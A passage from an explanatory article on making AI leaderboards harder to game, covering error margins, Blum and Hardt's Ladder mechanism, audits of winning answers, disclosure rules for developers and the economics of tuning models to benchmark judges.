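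Adding more opponents doesn't make the leaders distinguishable. The top two models on GDPval-AA are nine points apart, with margins of about 25 points each. If their errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 36 points, and shrinking it to nine would take about 16 times as many comparisons. On AA-Briefcase, the margins are about 10 points, so the 15-point gap between the top two models is just enough to separate them.

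These margins don't include how much the ratings would change with different judges. A leaderboard could show this by publishing each judge's ratings separately, and could list models as tied when the judges rank them in different orders. This would take little extra work, since the verdicts already exist, but fewer developers could advertise a first place.

### The Ladder mechanism

Error margins don't stop a developer from submitting repeatedly until luck produces a high score. In 2015 the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a remedy for machine-learning competitions, which they called the Ladder. It works on the best score published so far, B, and a fixed margin, η. When a new submission scores s,

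if s > B + η, publish s, rounded to the nearest multiple of η

otherwise, publish B again

In the earlier example of 16 equally good versions of a model, an ordinary leaderboard would publish a win rate of about 53% for the luckiest version, although its true rate is 50%. If B is 50% and the margin is 5 points, the chance that any of the 16 gets a new score is about 4%. With a margin of 3 points, the chance is about one half, so a small margin gives little protection.

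The Ladder also limits what a developer can learn. On an ordinary leaderboard, a developer can submit many random variations, keep those that score a fraction of a point higher and combine them, until the model fits the quirks of that particular test set. Under the Ladder, the developer would see the same score for nearly all those submissions. With a margin of 5 points, the published score can rise at most 20 times between 0 and 100, no matter how many models the developer submits.

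Blum and Hardt proved that with a suitable margin, the published best score differs from the true one by at most an amount of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 on an 805-question test raises this limit by about 12%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error that an attacker can cause grows with √k, so the same increase could make it ten times as large.

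The drawback is that real progress smaller than the margin goes unreported. With a five-point margin, the typical AlpacaEval gain of two points would never appear. Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the margin from the data, at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions. On real entries to a Kaggle competition, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

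For win rates, the Ladder works only if the test is private. Anyone can download AlpacaEval's instructions, run the judge and get the exact score. A developer could also open several accounts, each with its own ladder. In the theorem, the "true" score is the one the same judge would give on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If the judge overrates long answers on all of them, the true score is inflated too, and a long-winded model will clear the margin without overfitting to the test.

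### Reading the winning answers

Some distortions, such as the undone writing tasks that Liu and colleagues found, are obvious to anyone who reads the answers, and a small audit will catch them if they are common. If a tenth of a model's wins are for answers that don't do the task, a person who reads 30 randomly chosen wins has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one win in a hundred is like that, the person would have to read about 320 to have the same chance. Reading a few chatbot answers takes minutes, but checking a financial model or a legal memo can take an expert hours.

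Audits are less useful for close decisions. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on OpenAI's tasks, so one auditor's disagreement with the judge doesn't show that the judge was wrong. Developers could also adapt by leaving only errors that take a long time to find. A leaderboard would therefore benefit most from auditing a few answers from each new leader and publishing those answers so that others can check them too.

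### Rules for developers

Changing the test makes distortion harder. Rules on conduct are meant to stop developers from choosing what the public sees, and the most common is independent testing. In the interview with Latent Space, Hill-Smith recalled that Google had reported a score for Gemini 1.0 Ultra on the knowledge test MMLU using 32 worked examples per topic, to show a higher score than GPT-4's. For this reason, Artificial Analysis runs every model itself, in the same way.

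A developer could, though, supply a better model for testing before launch than the one it later sells. Artificial Analysis therefore also tests models through accounts that developers can't recognise as its own, which it calls its "mystery shopper policy". Hill-Smith said no company had objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat.

Running GPT-5.2 through Artificial Analysis's January 2026 index cost $2,322, according to The Decoder, compared with about $10 for AlpacaEval. Artificial Analysis funds its public tests partly by selling private ones to AI companies, which creates a conflict of interest similar to Arena's. Artificial Analysis says that nobody pays to appear on the public site.

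Developers could also be required to disclose every variant they tested. A reader who knew that a score was the best of 16 could discount it for luck. But outsiders can't verify the list when a developer runs the tests in-house. Medicine faced the same problem with unpublished trials, and since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that weren't registered before they began. AI conferences could set a similar condition for papers, but a company could still announce its model in a blog post.

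Developers can name the judge and say whether it or a related model was used in training with almost no effort. DeepSeek published both facts about R1. xAI didn't do so for Grok 4.1, so outsiders can't check how closely the models that graded it in training are related to the judge in its launch post. A leaderboard would have to require this disclosure from everyone, because developers who disclose voluntarily are at a disadvantage if readers mark down only their results.

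Ranking only released models would prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case. Artificial Analysis is less strict about this than Arena now is. In June it ranked Claude Fable 5 first in its index, noted that the model was "currently unavailable", and named Claude Opus 4.8 as the best available model. Labelling unavailable models preserves information that some readers want, but a headline or launch post can easily omit the label.

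### Does every repair become a new target?

A general objection to all these changes is that once a leaderboard publishes one, developers will optimise for the revised version. Hill-Smith accepted this, saying that there was "no silver bullet" except to keep building new tests. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that avoiding overfitting to public benchmarks depends on a team's self-restraint, and that teams feel pressure to overfit because everyone else does.

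The reply is that a repair doesn't have to make distortion impossible, only unprofitable. In the earlier example of two equal developers, if first place is worth V and tuning for the judge costs c, tuning raises a developer's result by

V/2 − c

whatever the other developer does. With V at 10, both tune as long as c is below 5, and neither does once c is above it. Private tasks, panels and factual checks all push c up. If fooling the judges costs as much as improving the work, developers may as well improve the work.

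A leaderboard can also lower V. Under Artificial Analysis's formula, 100 extra Elo points on AA-Briefcase add only 0.75 points to a model's index score, because the benchmark carries 15% of the weight. A developer can still advertise the Elo rating separately.

The reply holds only if developers face similar costs, which they don't. A large company can hire experts to write practice tasks like AA-Briefcase's and pay for verdicts from every judge on the panel. A small team can't, so an expensive repair may keep only the small team from tuning to the test. Tuning also gets easier as developers learn how a test works, so the test's owner has to keep changing it. Artificial Analysis revised its index in June, August, September and October 2026.
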